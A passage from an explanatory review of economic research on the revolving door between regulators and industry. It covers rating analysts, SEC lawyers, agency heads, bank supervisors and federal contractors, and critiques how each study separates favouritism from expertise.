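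Tabakovic and Wollmann estimate the inflation at roughly 10 per cent of a standard deviation in ratings, which is modest. By the same measure, the 8.5-point gap for patent examiners is about 18 per cent of a standard deviation. The two outcomes are too different for a close comparison, but a larger effect among examiners would make sense, because examiners decide alone while analysts have to persuade a committee. Investors may also stop trusting an agency whose ratings are poor, whereas applicants for US patents have no other office to go to.

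Equity analysts, who advise investors on shares, behave similarly. *The Revolving Door of Sell-Side Analysts* (Lourie, 2019) found that analysts who joined a company they covered had issued biased earnings forecasts, target prices and recommendations in their final year as analysts. According to ProMarket, an earlier version of the study found them more optimistic about the future employer and more pessimistic about its rivals. Part of the gap such a study finds between the future employer and other firms could therefore come from harshness towards rivals. Investors comparing two companies would be misled either way, but an unfairly bad report would also harm the rival.

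Analysts can also contribute to inflated ratings after they leave an agency. *Revolving Rating Analysts and Ratings of Mortgage-Backed and Asset-Backed Securities* found that issuers employing more former rating analysts were more likely to have inflated ratings on their new securities. Those analysts no longer worked at the agencies, so the likely causes are their contacts there and their knowledge of how agencies assess deals.

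### Why accurate analysts were also more likely to be hired

Cornaggia and colleagues asked whether analysts favoured the firms they later joined. Kempf (2020), in *The job rating game*, also asked how good the analysts' work was overall. She followed 245 analysts at Moody's who issued 24,406 ratings between 2000 and 2009. The ratings covered securitised debt, in which a bank bundles mortgages or other loans and sells investors shares in the repayments. Twenty-seven per cent of the analysts later joined a leading investment bank that arranged such deals, and 13 per cent joined one whose deals they had rated.

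Kempf measured accuracy by how far Moody's later moved a rating. In a 2017 draft, she used the change over three years, which averaged 2.7 steps on a 21-step scale. A separate team at Moody's makes these corrections, so analysts can't protect their own records. She compared analysts who rated the same type of debt in the same half-year, because some types were much harder to rate than others.

More accurate analysts were more likely to get jobs at the banks. An analyst one standard deviation more accurate than average was 5.5 percentage points more likely to join one by the end of the following half-year, compared with an average chance of 7 per cent. In the raw data, the most accurate quarter of analysts were more than twice as likely to join a leading bank as the least accurate quarter. Kempf found a similar relationship when she measured accuracy using investors' actual losses, which the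 correcting team could not influence, although the evidence was statistically weak over three years and stronger over five.

This evidence compares different analysts, and the banks may simply have picked the most talented ones. To find out whether the prospect of a job made analysts work harder, Kempf also compared the same analyst at different times. She used two things that changed an analyst's chances of being hired: sudden changes in the demand for investment bankers, and the departure to banks of colleagues who had joined Moody's in the same year but rated other types of debt. By both methods, she estimated that a one-standard-deviation rise in the chance of being hired improved accuracy by 38 to 44 per cent.

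Those effects are large. The second method assumes that a colleague's departure affects an analyst's work only by changing the analyst's own prospects. A departure might also unsettle the remaining analysts, but that would presumably make them less accurate. The 2017 draft used a different event and found an effect in the same direction. When a new investment bank entered the market for one type of debt, the errors of the analysts who rated it fell by about one step relative to those of other analysts. The improvement came mainly from analysts whose backgrounds made a move to banking more likely, such as those with little previous work experience, whereas a general change in the market should have affected everyone who rated that type of debt.

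### How favouritism and accuracy fit together

Kempf also found favouritism. In the 2017 draft, she compared Moody's rating of each deal with those of S&P and Fitch to see whether the analyst had been relatively optimistic. Optimism improved an analyst's chances of being hired soon afterwards by the bank that had arranged the deal, but not of being hired by it later or by banks in general. The effect was about a quarter as large as that of the analyst's overall accuracy.

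In Kempf's other drafts, too, the future employer is an exception to analysts' generally good work, though the measures changed between versions. A 2016 version reported that analysts who left for investment banks were generally more accurate than their peers, but no better on the securities of their future employers. A later working paper, which ProMarket described, found that their accuracy on those securities deteriorated just before they left.

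Kempf argues that this pattern explains much of the disagreement in the literature. Studies of only officials' dealings with their future employers tend to find favours, while studies of all their work tend to find that officials who later leave perform well in their jobs. Tabakovic and Wollmann's results are similarly mixed. Patents from examiners who later left received 6 to 9 per cent more citations than those from other examiners, despite the shortfall on patents for future employers.

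Kempf concludes that for rating agencies the gain in accuracy outweighs the favours, mainly because the favours affected so few ratings. Of the 66 analysts who joined a leading bank, only 14 had rated one of its deals during their last year at Moody's. Her evidence on favouritism therefore comes from a small number of people, and it may understate how strongly an analyst would favour a future employer. The balance could be quite different for AI evaluators, who have only a few possible employers and regularly work on all of them.

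The gain in accuracy also depended on banks being able to tell which analysts were good. Moody's names analysts in its press releases, and its later corrections show which of them made mistakes. According to ProMarket, Kempf thinks the findings apply to public officials only to the extent that outsiders can see individual performance, personal reputations matter, and the hiring industry requires a lot of skill.

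## How officials who leave compare with those who stay: securities enforcement

Between-official studies compare officials who later leave for industry with those who stay. The patent and credit studies mostly tested whether an official favours one particular firm. Between-official studies test whether leavers are stricter or more lenient in their work as a whole, which matters to an agency deciding whether to hire people who will probably move on. The main weakness of this design is selection. People choose whether to leave, so leavers and stayers may differ in ability or preferences, regardless of their incentives.

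The best example is a study of trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets. In *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes*, deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) asked whether lawyers who later joined private law firms had been more or less aggressive while they worked for the government. Those firms defend companies against the SEC, so they are both the SEC lawyers' usual opponents and their most likely next employers.

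### How the study measured careers and toughness

The SEC can bring a case before an administrative judge or sue in federal court. Only the court dockets list the SEC's lawyers, so deHaan and colleagues could study only lawsuits. They collected 284 suits over misstated accounts from 1990 to 2007, which involved 336 SEC lawyers. Many suits had several lawyers and some lawyers worked on several suits, so the sample contains 666 pairs of a lawyer and a suit.

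They then traced each lawyer's career through legal directories, web searches and the statements that former SEC staff must file. When they stopped collecting data in July 2011, 196 of the lawyers were still at the SEC, 103 had joined private law firms, and 37 had gone elsewhere, for example to a corporation. They counted only the 103 as revolving-door lawyers and put the 37 in the comparison group with those who had stayed, though moving them made little difference to the results.

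Some law firms have much more use for SEC experience than others. The researchers scored each lawyer's new firm by the number of times it had defended a client in their sample. Lawyers who moved to Latham & Watkins, for example, scored six because the firm had done so six times. Lawyers who stayed, or who joined an employer that never appeared in the sample, scored zero. The human capital hypothesis predicts that the lawyers with high scores were the toughest, and the quid pro quo hypothesis predicts that they were the softest.

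The study used three measures of toughness:

- the damages that the SEC collected, which had a median of only $84,000 and were zero in a quarter of the pairings;
- whether criminal proceedings accompanied the suit, as they did in 45 per cent of the pairings;
- whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive personally, as it did in 54 per cent.

Winning was no use as a measure because 93 per cent of the cases settled, and a settlement can mean either that the SEC all but dropped the charges or that the company accepted every penalty.

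### The lawyers who joined specialist firms

The raw figures show a clear pattern on two of the three measures.

| Lawyer's later career | Pairings | With criminal proceedings | With the chief executive charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed at the SEC, or left for an employer other than a law firm | 478 | 42% | 52% |
| Joined any law firm | 188 | 51% | 60% |
| Joined a firm that appeared at least twice | 59 | 56% | 73% |
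| Joined a firm that appeared at least four times | 33 | 63% | 82% |

Average damages hardly differed between the groups. deHaan and colleagues then adjusted for the company's size and finances, the severity of the fraud, press coverage, the size of the SEC's team, and the lawyer's education and experience. After these adjustments, lawyers who joined law firms of any kind performed much like the others, except that they won larger damages in cases with damages.

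The new firm's score mattered more. The researchers calculated that one more appearance was associated with 28 per cent higher damages, a 6.8 per cent higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 per cent higher likelihood of a charge against the chief executive. The first two results are statistically significant at the usual level, and the third narrowly misses it. The researchers concluded that the evidence on the whole supports the human capital hypothesis.

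The figure for damages is probably too high. It matches the regression's coefficient on the logarithm of the score, not on the score itself. If the researchers added one before taking logarithms, as they did for press coverage, going from one appearance to two corresponds to an increase of about 12 per cent. The correction would make the effect smaller but would not change its direction.

### Whether the job prospect made them tougher

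Specialist firms may instead hire the best lawyers, who would have been tough anyway. In 36 per cent of the pairings involving lawyers who joined law firms, the lawyer had an elite law degree, compared with 17 per cent of the others. deHaan and colleagues adjusted for this, and also added each lawyer's estimated likelihood of leaving to the regressions. The results barely changed. But these adjustments can only account for differences recorded in the data, and a law firm that has faced a lawyer in court, or has asked around, knows much more about that lawyer's ability than a researcher can learn from a CV.

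The researchers also argue that if ability were the whole explanation, all the good lawyers who left would have been tough, not just those who joined specialist firms. But specialist firms may be better at recognising a good SEC lawyer.

The SEC also did not assign cases at random, whereas the patent office more or less does. Lawyers who later joined law firms had worked on cases involving smaller companies. These companies were more likely to collapse, and their share prices had fallen further when the misconduct came to light. Lawyers who joined the specialists had also worked in larger teams. Perhaps the worst frauds attract criminal prosecutors, and law firms like to hire people who have worked on such frauds. Adjusting for severity reduces this problem but is unlikely to remove it.

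deHaan and colleagues suggest that the distinction between ability and effort is not necessarily relevant to policy, since the public gets tougher enforcement either way. It is relevant to whether a government should restrict later employment. If the prospect of a job makes lawyers work harder, a ban would weaken their effort. If firms only pick out lawyers who were already good, a ban would keep those lawyers at the SEC for longer, although it might also make them harder to recruit.

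The *Journal of Accounting and Economics* published Hayes's (2015) *Discussion of “The revolving door and the SEC’s enforcement outcomes”* alongside the study. Hayes questioned how the study measured incentives and oversight, its two main elements. She called the study interesting and creative but judged that "its limitations are too great to allow for meaningful conclusions".

Both measures have serious problems. The study infers what lawyers wanted from where they ended up, so someone who spent years hoping for a job at a specialist firm but never got an offer counts as not having wanted one. The three outcomes used to measure oversight depend on more than one lawyer's effort. A whole team works on each case, the Justice Department decides whether to bring criminal charges, and the SEC sometimes forgoes damages because shareholders, who were the victims of the fraud, would end up paying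 them. Hayes's verdict still seems a little too harsh. The study is weak evidence that job prospects make lawyers tougher, but it is reasonable evidence against the idea that lawyers who leave are generally soft in the cases they bring to court.

### How an average can hide a favour

Even a perfect measure of toughness would leave another problem. In an invented example, each official at an agency decides 2,000 applications, 100 of them from a firm that some of the officials hope to join.

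| | Ordinary applications approved (of 1,900) | Future employer's applications approved (of 100) | All approvals (of 2,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official who later leaves | 1,140 (60%) | 70 (70%) | 1,210 (60.5%) |
| Official who stays | 1,235 (65%) | 65 (65%) | 1,300 (65%) |

The officials who leave look stricter on average by 4.5 percentage points, so a study that compared averages would count them as support for the human capital hypothesis. Yet they approve ten more of the future employer's 100 applications than they would by their usual standard. Even if they approved all 100, their average approval rate would be only 62 per cent. At the original rates, the future employer would have to submit half of the applications they handle before their average matched that of the officials who stay.

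The error is worse if the officials who leave are stricter by temperament than those who stay. Suppose the leavers would approve 60 per cent of ordinary applications even if no firm ever hired a former official. The only effect of the prospect of a job is then the ten extra approvals. A researcher who looked at the averages would wrongly conclude that this prospect made the leavers stricter, and would miss that it made them more lenient.

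The SEC data could not have shown this kind of favour, because none of the lawyers joined a firm they had litigated against. deHaan and colleagues suggest that lawyers avoid such moves because they would look bad. The researchers also looked for lawyers who had joined a firm that shared a defence with one of their opponents. They found four, but in three of those cases the firms worked together only after the lawyer had left the SEC. The study therefore provides very little evidence about how SEC lawyers treat the firms that later hire them.

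Any such favours may well come earlier, when the SEC decides whether to sue. A law firm that persuades the SEC to drop an investigation never appears in the data as an opponent, and the SEC does not disclose the investigations it drops. The researchers tried to get round this by examining scandals with heavy press coverage, in which the SEC had little choice but to sue. In those cases, a lawyer could have done a favour only through a milder penalty. Lawyers bound for specialist firms were no milder in those cases than in others. But favours would be riskiest in cases that newspapers were following, so the result is only weak evidence that lawyers did no favours in other cases.

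### Where signs of rent seeking appear

deHaan and colleagues report two exceptions to their main finding, which they describe as some evidence of rent seeking.

The first concerns lawyers at the SEC's headquarters in Washington, who have more opportunity to build connections with senior officials. At other offices, lawyers who went on to specialist firms had worked on more cases with criminal proceedings. In Washington, lawyers bound for specialist firms were about as likely as their colleagues to have had such cases, so by this measure they were neither tougher nor more lenient. The other two measures showed no difference between Washington and other offices.

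The second exception is that the SEC collected lower damages when the defending law firms employed more of its former lawyers. Criminal proceedings and charges against chief executives were unaffected. The New York Times' *Study Questions Risk of S.E.C. Revolving Door* (2012) reported that an early draft of the study had found no effect on damages. The lower damages may reflect the former lawyers' contacts and inside knowledge rather than current SEC staff's hopes of future jobs.

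Stronger evidence that officials have influence after leaving comes from the SEC's more routine work of reviewing companies' financial filings. When staff have doubts about a filing, they send the company a comment letter. *The SEC Revolving Door and Comment Letters* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) reports that companies that used former SEC lawyers to respond had about 32 per cent lower odds of amending the filing than companies that used other lawyers. Lawyers who had recently left the SEC accounted for the result. The researchers take this as a sign that personal contacts matter, but recent leavers also have the most current knowledge of what the staff will accept.

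deHaan and colleagues also looked at lawyers' last year at the SEC, when favours to a future employer should be most tempting. The SEC was less likely to charge the chief executive in cases that ended within a year of the lawyer's departure. This is hard to interpret, because a lawyer who has already secured a job has less reason to impress anyone, and so might ease off under either hypothesis. Comparing the same lawyer's last year with earlier years would help, but only 15 of the lawyers who joined law firms had cases in both periods. The differences among those 15 were not statistically significant, and with so few people only a very large change would have been.

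### The heads of federal agencies

In *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway*, Duchin and Wang (2024) studied agency heads rather than trial lawyers, who apply rules that other people have written. They followed the careers of roughly 500 heads of 50 federal agencies that issued fines between 2000 and 2022. They defined a revolving-door regulator as a head who had worked in the private sector for more than six consecutive months both before and after running the agency. About 48 per cent of the heads in a typical year met that definition.

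Unlike the definition in the SEC study, this one excludes career civil servants who take their first private job after running an agency, even though they may have been thinking about that job for years. The results therefore mix the effect of having come from industry with the effect of hoping to go back.

Duchin and Wang compared different heads of the same agency, adjusting for the year and for personal characteristics. Agencies took 53 per cent more enforcement actions a year under revolving-door heads than under other heads. Their count of new rules, weighted by importance, was also 17 per cent higher, and the increase came from rules that added regulation rather than removed it. The rules were also longer and more complex. On three measures based on the text, such as the number of words like "must" and "shall", revolving-door heads were 45 to 60 per cent more likely to oversee rules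 of above-median complexity.

One would not expect this if these officials were generally doing industry's bidding. Duchin and Wang think the stricter enforcement and extra rules fit two explanations. One is that the heads want to demonstrate competence, as the human capital hypothesis predicts. The other, which they call "bureaucratic capital", is close to the regulatory schooling hypothesis. They measured complexity to examine it and consider those results most consistent with it.

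Duchin and Wang report that revolving-door heads collected 486 per cent more in penalties than other heads, or $831 million more per year, but a difference that large is not credible. The average for all heads was $171 million. If nearly half of them had collected $831 million more than the others, that average would be at least $398 million, even if the others had collected nothing. The likely cause of the inflated estimate is that the paper took logarithms of data with many zeros. In at least a quarter of the observations the agency imposed no penalties, and on a logarithmic scale a move from nothing to a modest fine looks like an enormous increase. The 53 per cent figure for enforcement actions also relies on logarithms, so it is uncertain too, though its size is plausible.

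Selection is a problem here as well, because a president who wants an active agency may choose an ambitious lawyer from private practice to head it. Large cases also take years, and Duchin and Wang credited each penalty to whoever headed the agency on the day it was imposed, who may have inherited the case. They compared heads of the same agency, so an agency whose heads nearly all had the same kind of career adds almost nothing to the result. The SEC is one of these, with 97 per cent revolving-door heads, so the paper does little to confirm or contradict the study of SEC trial lawyers.

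Duchin and Wang also found that heads who had enforced more strictly later worked at firms with higher sales per employee, which the paper treats as a sign of a better-run firm. But sales per employee depend heavily on the industry, so this is weak evidence that employers reward strictness. *Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025), a summary of this work, reports the same main findings.

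### The cases that critics cite

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, has used public records and interviews to argue that the revolving door weakens the SEC. Former SEC employees must file a statement if they plan to represent a client before the agency within two years of leaving. POGO's *Revolving Regulators* (2011) counted 219 people who filed 789 of these statements between 2006 and 2010, including one who filed within two days of leaving. *Dangerous Liaisons* (2013) counted more than 400 people and almost 2,000 statements between 2001 and 2010.

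These figures show that many people go through the revolving door at the SEC. The true number is higher, because the duty to file ends after two years and POGO found people who seemed to have ignored it. The figures don't show that anyone was lenient. In the vast majority of the statements in the first report, the former employee affirmed that they had not worked on the matter while at the SEC.

The more serious evidence comes from the SEC's own inspector general, who investigates misconduct at the agency. POGO cites cases in which the inspector general found that the revolving door appeared to have helped firms fend off enforcement or other oversight, including cases involving Bear Stearns, the investment bank that failed in 2008, and Allen Stanford's Ponzi scheme. These cases are too few to show how common the problem is, but they concern the SEC's decision whether to act at all, which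 the statistical study could not cover. A single failure at that stage can cost investors far more than slightly tougher penalties elsewhere would save them.

POGO's *Dangerous Liaisons* made a similar point about a study of SEC enforcement, apparently an early version of the one by deHaan and colleagues, which it criticised for covering "only a sliver of the SEC's work" and leaving out decisions to drop investigations. The researchers acknowledge the same limits. POGO concedes that it is hard to show case by case that the revolving door causes weak enforcement, but argues that it also shapes the culture of the whole agency. That may be true, but a general change in culture would affect those who stay as much as those who leave, so comparing the two groups could not detect it.

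### Senior officials who arrive from private practice

Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, argue that critics and economists have both concentrated on the SEC's staff lawyers when they should have looked at the heads of its divisions. Staff work closely together and several levels of supervisors review their work, so an individual lawyer has little chance to trade leniency for a job. Division heads have much more freedom, because they decide which problems the agency pursues and how it thinks about them.

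Until the early 1980s, the SEC promoted most of its division heads from its own staff. From the late 1990s, it recruited more and more of them from the private sector. Cox and Thomas worry more about the outlook these recruits bring with them than about bargains.

If they are right about the staff, their argument also weakens the support for the human capital hypothesis, because deHaan and colleagues have to assume that individual lawyers can affect the outcome of a case. A lawyer who cannot soften a penalty without a supervisor noticing probably cannot do much to toughen one alone either. The link between tough cases and specialist jobs would then be due more to which lawyers worked on which cases.

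Cox and Thomas give Mary Jo White as the standard example of a senior official who moved in both directions. She defended financial institutions at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton before she became chair of the SEC, and she returned to the firm in 2017. As chair, she had to recuse herself from more than four dozen cases because of ties to her former firm and clients or to her husband's law firm. Critics said that the recusals delayed settlements and, in at least one case, made a lighter punishment possible. Recusal can therefore weaken an agency even when it protects against a conflict of interest, especially if the recused official runs the agency.

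The evidence that people from industry are softer is mixed. deHaan and colleagues had information on earlier careers for 195 of their pairings, and found no difference in toughness between lawyers who had come from law firms and those who had not. More recent research by Kubic and Toynbee, described in McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, found that SEC staff who review companies' accounts were less likely to flag errors if they had industry ties. McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* adds that this bias fades as reviewers gain several years' experience in government. Reviewers who wanted to return to industry would have no obvious reason to become stricter with time, so the fading suggests that the bias comes more from habits and loyalties formed in the old job than from hopes of a new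 one.

None of this research directly tests Cox and Thomas's claim about division heads. Cox and Thomas document who got the posts, but not whether enforcement weakened as a result, and Duchin and Wang's findings suggest that agency heads with private-sector careers can be very active. An active agency can still neglect problems that its leaders' former clients would rather it ignored, and a count of enforcement actions would not show this. Cox and Thomas therefore aim their proposed remedies at the agenda, suggesting that each outside recruit have a deputy promoted from the staff and that some of the agenda-setting move outside the SEC.

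## Job flows and company outcomes: banking and federal agencies

In the US, bank supervision is harder to study than patents or lawsuits because its main verdicts, examiners' ratings of each bank from 1 (best) to 5, are confidential. Economists have therefore looked for indirect signs of favours. Some track moves between government and industry and test whether fewer officials leave when enforcement is harsh. Others test whether firms that hire former officials benefited before the hire or only afterwards.

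Studies of job flows and company outcomes don't measure how an official treated a firm, so they can detect favours only if those favours are common or large enough to affect totals and averages.

### When people join and leave bank regulators

Lucca and colleagues built career histories from CVs on a professional networking website. They found 35,604 profiles of people who had worked for a US bank regulator, or 34,064 after removing duplicates, and followed their moves from 1988 to 2013. About 60 per cent of the profiles were of people from the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, which also supervises banks. The sample covers all kinds of employees, including many at the Fed who never examine a bank, so it represents the agencies' workforce better than it represents their examiners.

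Moves into and out of regulatory jobs followed the economy. In non-recession years before the financial crisis, an average of 3 to 3.5 per cent of the people in the sample left a regulator for the private sector each year, with a peak of 5 per cent in the 1990s. The rate fell by more than a percentage point around recessions. More people left regulators when banks in their state were profitable, and more joined when banks there were failing. Duchin and colleagues found that senior federal regulators' moves follow both economic cycles and elections.

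Turnover, counting moves in both directions, was about 9 per cent a year, while about 20 per cent of a comparison group of private-sector workers changed jobs each year. This pattern doesn't favour any of the three hypotheses, since people would leave when banks were hiring regardless of what had earned them the job.

### Keeping skilled staff

Regulators seem to have found it harder over time to keep staff. Lucca and colleagues estimate that 88 per cent of those who joined a regulator in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64 per cent of those who joined in 2008. Both figures come from a straight line fitted through all the years, not from counts of those two groups. People with a master's degree, a doctorate or a law degree stayed about two years less than others, a big difference given the median stay of six years.

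The CVs may exaggerate both patterns. Someone who spent a year at a regulator in 1988 might have left it off their CV by 2013, which would make early recruits appear to have stayed longer on average than they did. The researchers also classified people by the highest degree on their CV, so a junior employee who left the Fed and later earned an MBA counts as a highly educated employee who left. Still, the fall in three-year stays is 24 percentage points, or 18 after adjusting for education and seniority, so some of it is probably real.

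Legal History Blog (2023) describes research on American bank supervision in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when agency heads used the constant loss of experienced examiners to argue for better pay. They also thought the losses helped the banking system, which had many small banks and few trained bankers. The prospect of a later job in banking allowed them to recruit competent staff at low pay. If that is still true, the rate of departure is high partly because the prospect of leaving for industry helps agencies recruit good people. Lucca and colleagues warn that tighter restrictions on leaving, with no other change to the job, could make it harder to attract and keep talent.

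### Enforcement and departures

To test the explanations for the revolving door, Lucca and colleagues measured each federal agency's strictness by counting the most severe public orders it issued in each state and year. These were cease-and-desist orders (which can restrict a bank's growth or force it to sell assets), mandatory restrictions on banks with too little capital, and suspensions or terminations of deposit insurance. The researchers left out fines and orders removing people from banking, because these generally punish individuals for breaking the law and have less to do with the bank's soundness.

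Lucca and colleagues found that slightly more regulators left for industry when enforcement was intense, whereas the quid pro quo hypothesis predicts fewer. When an agency issued about seven more orders in a state (one standard deviation), the share of people joining a regulator rose by 1.7 percentage points and the share leaving for the private sector rose by 0.3 points. The average yearly rates were about 5.5 per cent for joining and 3.5 per cent for leaving.

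Lucca and colleagues consider this inconsistent with quid pro quo and broadly consistent with regulatory schooling, which predicts more movement in both directions. They also cite their earlier work with Sumit Agarwal, which found that more state regulators moved to the private sector when they had rated banks more harshly.

The rise in joining is weak evidence for schooling. When banks are in trouble, an agency needs more staff and also issues more orders, so people may be taking the jobs on offer without any plan to sell their knowledge later. The researchers also acknowledge that the count of orders does not directly measure how complex the rules are.

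The rise in departures is small, and part of it may come from how Lucca and colleagues measured it. They counted departures as a share of everyone in the sample, including people who were not working for a regulator that year. An agency that has just expanded has more employees who could leave, so this share can rise even if each employee is no more likely to leave. However, departures were lower when bad loans and bank failures were higher, so troubled banks alone can't explain why departures rose with the number of orders.

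A bigger problem is that totals for a whole state could hide favours to individual banks. Suppose an agency would normally issue 20 orders in a bad year. One examiner persuades her superiors to spare a bank she hopes to join, so the agency issues 19. Ten of her colleagues leave for banks that need help complying with their orders. A study of state totals would show heavy enforcement and many departures, which would look like evidence against quid pro quo, even though one official had traded a favour for a job.

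Lucca and colleagues call their own test "admittedly naïve" and say that it can't rule out distortions at a finer level. The test provides evidence against the idea that regulators' staff usually get bank jobs by being lenient, but very little evidence about whether an individual examiner favours a particular bank.

American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* reports that federal auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) urged the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many banks, to rotate its supervisors between posts. The GAO had found in 2024 that the FDIC did not require this for certain case managers, which it said could compromise their independence. The GAO was warning of a risk and had not proven that any manager favoured a bank. Long familiarity with a bank could make a supervisor lenient even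 without the hope of a job there.

### Share prices when a firm hires a former regulator

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) reports that 495 of the 6,430 directors and executive officers at the large American companies in the S&P 500 had worked in government before taking their current jobs. Of the 500 companies, 298 had at least one such person.

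*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, by Shive and Forster, examines how investors reacted when financial firms gave senior jobs to former employees of six regulators, including the Fed, the FDIC and the SEC, between 2001 and 2015. On the day a firm announced the hire, its shares rose by an average of 0.6 per cent relative to its industry. The average gain was 0.8 per cent if the recruit joined the board or became one of the top three executives. Other changes among the top three executives brought no gain on average. For a bank worth $10 billion, a 0.6 per cent rise is $60 million, far more than the recruit is likely to cost.

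A rise in the share price shows that investors expect the firm to earn more or be safer, but it doesn't show why. A former regulator might help a bank avoid bad loans and costly rule violations, or might get it gentler treatment from old colleagues, and investors would value either. They might also take the hire as a sign that the bank has decided to deal with its problems, in which case the gain would have little to do with the person hired. The salary premium that Shive and Forster found for former regulators is ambiguous for the same reason.

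The firms' later behaviour is more informative. In the quarter after the hire, firm-specific share-price volatility fell by about 7.5 per cent of its average. The firms also borrowed less relative to their size and paid lower dividends. Firms with former regulators in senior posts were more likely to have a chief risk officer and to have a board risk committee. Most of these effects were stronger when the recruit came from an agency that mainly monitors banks' risks, such as the FDIC, than from one that mainly polices markets, such as the SEC.

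The results favour expertise over influence. Influence could explain a steadier share price, because a bank with contacts at its regulator can expect fewer unpleasant surprises, but it doesn't explain why a bank would borrow less and cut its dividend. A bank that expected lenient treatment would, if anything, be freer to take more risk. However, Shive and Forster think that firms often hire a former regulator because they already see a need to reduce risk, perhaps after pressure from the agency. Such a firm might have become safer whomever it hired.

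Shive and Forster also found no fall in risk when a firm hired from an agency that did not regulate it, so government experience in general is unlikely to explain the fall after hires from a firm's own regulator. This doesn't show whether knowledge or contacts explain it, because a firm has little use for either at an agency it never deals with. They found little evidence of lower fines or less regulatory activity in the two years before and after a hire. Because they could observe only public actions, they conclude only that any quid pro quo "is not flagrant".

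Brezis and Cariolle put more weight on influence. They studied the 20 biggest "diversified banks" in the United States and found that the top five were more likely to hire regulators with a lot of what they call "bureaucratic capital". They think this gives the largest banks an unfair advantage. But the largest banks can also pay the most, so they would probably attract the most sought-after regulators even if they wanted only expertise.

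### Bankers who become supervisors in Europe

Moves from finance into regulators make it a little easier to separate competence from influence, because a better supervisor should affect every bank while a friendly one should help only some. In *The Reverse Revolving Door in the Supervision of European Banks*, Colonnello, Koetter and colleagues (2026) collected the CVs of 185 executive directors at 13 national supervisors in the ten largest EU economies. The data cover 2002 to 2019 and include Britain. Almost 40 per cent of the directors had worked in finance, and about a quarter had been managers there.

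When one of these authorities appointed a former finance professional, the share prices of the banks it supervised generally did not react. The exception was 19 cases in which the new director had once worked for a listed bank that the authority directly supervised. That bank's shares rose briefly. If investors had expected more competent supervision, other banks' shares should have risen too, so Colonnello and colleagues think investors expected the bank to benefit from being close to its supervisor. They accept that they can't fully separate this explanation from competence.

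The sample is small, at nineteen appointments, and the gains did not last. The gains also reflect investors' hopes, which may not match what the supervisors did. The researchers found little evidence that directors with a finance background affected banks' capital or growth over longer periods, but those estimates are imprecise.

The study also followed 41 directors with a finance background who had left their boards by 2019. Of these, 23 went back to the private sector, all into finance, but only six joined a bank and only one returned to a former employer. So if supervisors did favour their old banks, loyalty is a more likely reason than the hope of going back.

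### Government contracts before and after a hire

Emery and Faccio (2025), in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, used timing to test two explanations for why firms hire federal officials. A firm that gives an official a job in return for a favour should benefit before the hire, while a firm that wants the official's knowledge should benefit afterwards. Emery and Faccio tracked 420,153 people in top positions at 12,869 American firms from 2000 to 2018, and compared their careers with the contracts that 187 federal agencies awarded.

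About half of the firms had at least one former official in a top position. In a typical year, 18 per cent had someone who had joined within two years of leaving government. The median gap between leaving government and joining the firm was about five weeks, so these people arrived with current knowledge and contacts.

The results on fines come from a 2021 draft, *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, also by Emery and Faccio, because the 2025 paper does not cover fines. The draft used 41 agencies and counted officials who had moved within three years. The table shows the change in a firm's yearly chance of a contract or a fine from the official's old agency, compared with three or more years before the hire. Asterisks mark statistically significant estimates.

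| Year | Chance of a contract (2025 paper) | Chance of a fine (2021 draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Two years before the hire | +1.1 points | +0.1 points |
| One year before | +2.1 points* | 0.0 points |
| Year of the hire | +1.5 points | +1.8 points* |
| One year after | +2.2 points* | +0.5 points |
| Two years after | +2.4 points* | +0.4 points |
| Three or more years after | +2.0 points* | +0.6 points |

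The average chance of a contract was only 2.75 per cent, so the increases after the hire were large, at 74 to 87 per cent of that average. Emery and Faccio conclude that the evidence mostly supports their "knowledge" hypothesis. Contracts did not become more frequent when a firm hired someone who had left the agency longer ago, typically 14 years earlier. This suggests that what recruits bring goes out of date.

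However, the firms were already winning more contracts in the year before the hire, and that increase is nearly as large as the one afterwards. In their summary for ProMarket, *New Research Shows the Revolving Door Costs Taxpayers Billions* (2025), Emery and Faccio mention only the later increase. In the paper, they suggest that firms may hire officials to help carry out contracts they have just won. This is plausible, but the pattern would look the same if firms hired officials as a reward for helping them win the contracts.

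They tested the earlier increase in two more ways. When they compared the hiring firms with similar firms in the same industry, it shrank to 1.4 points and was no longer significant, while the later increases remained, which helps their case. They also looked at presidential appointees who moved in the year after an election, since they can do favours and often expect to lose their jobs. They report no evidence of extra contracts before the moves, but the estimates for this small group are so imprecise that the test would have missed an effect several times larger than the one in the table.

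Their "knowledge" also includes personal connections, so a benefit after the hire does not necessarily indicate expertise. The results on price increases suggest that a former official may also know how to win with a low bid and raise the price later. Firms without a recent official in a top position renegotiated 0.86 per cent of their contracts to a higher price, compared with 2.1 per cent for firms with one, whose average price increase was also larger. The effect was concentrated in fixed-price contracts, which tend to cover simpler work, so project complexity does not seem to be the reason.

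Emery and Faccio estimate the extra cost to the government at $27.5 billion over the whole period. This figure is very rough because they applied average percentage increases to the total value of the contracts, even though their own estimates show much smaller percentage increases for larger contracts when firms renegotiated them.

### Fines and the year of the hire

Fines rose by 1.8 percentage points in the year a firm hired a former official, from an average of about 0.1 per cent, and then returned to roughly their usual level. They did not fall before the hire, as the quid pro quo hypothesis predicts they would. Firms probably look for someone who understands an agency when that agency is causing them trouble. The 2025 paper similarly found that firms appointed more former officials in the year after an agency's regulations became more restrictive.

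The spike in fines doesn't show that the officials who moved were strict. A large agency may have fined the firm without the future recruit working on the case. The official could also have argued for a smaller fine, and the data would still record a fine. And an investigation can take years, so officials may have made the important decisions before the year of the penalty.

The 2021 draft reported an exception for officials who moved in the year after a presidential election. The firms that hired them had tended to pay less in fines and win more contracts in the year before the move, though the result for fines was only weakly significant. Emery and Faccio saw this as possible evidence of quid pro quo by officials who expected to lose their posts.

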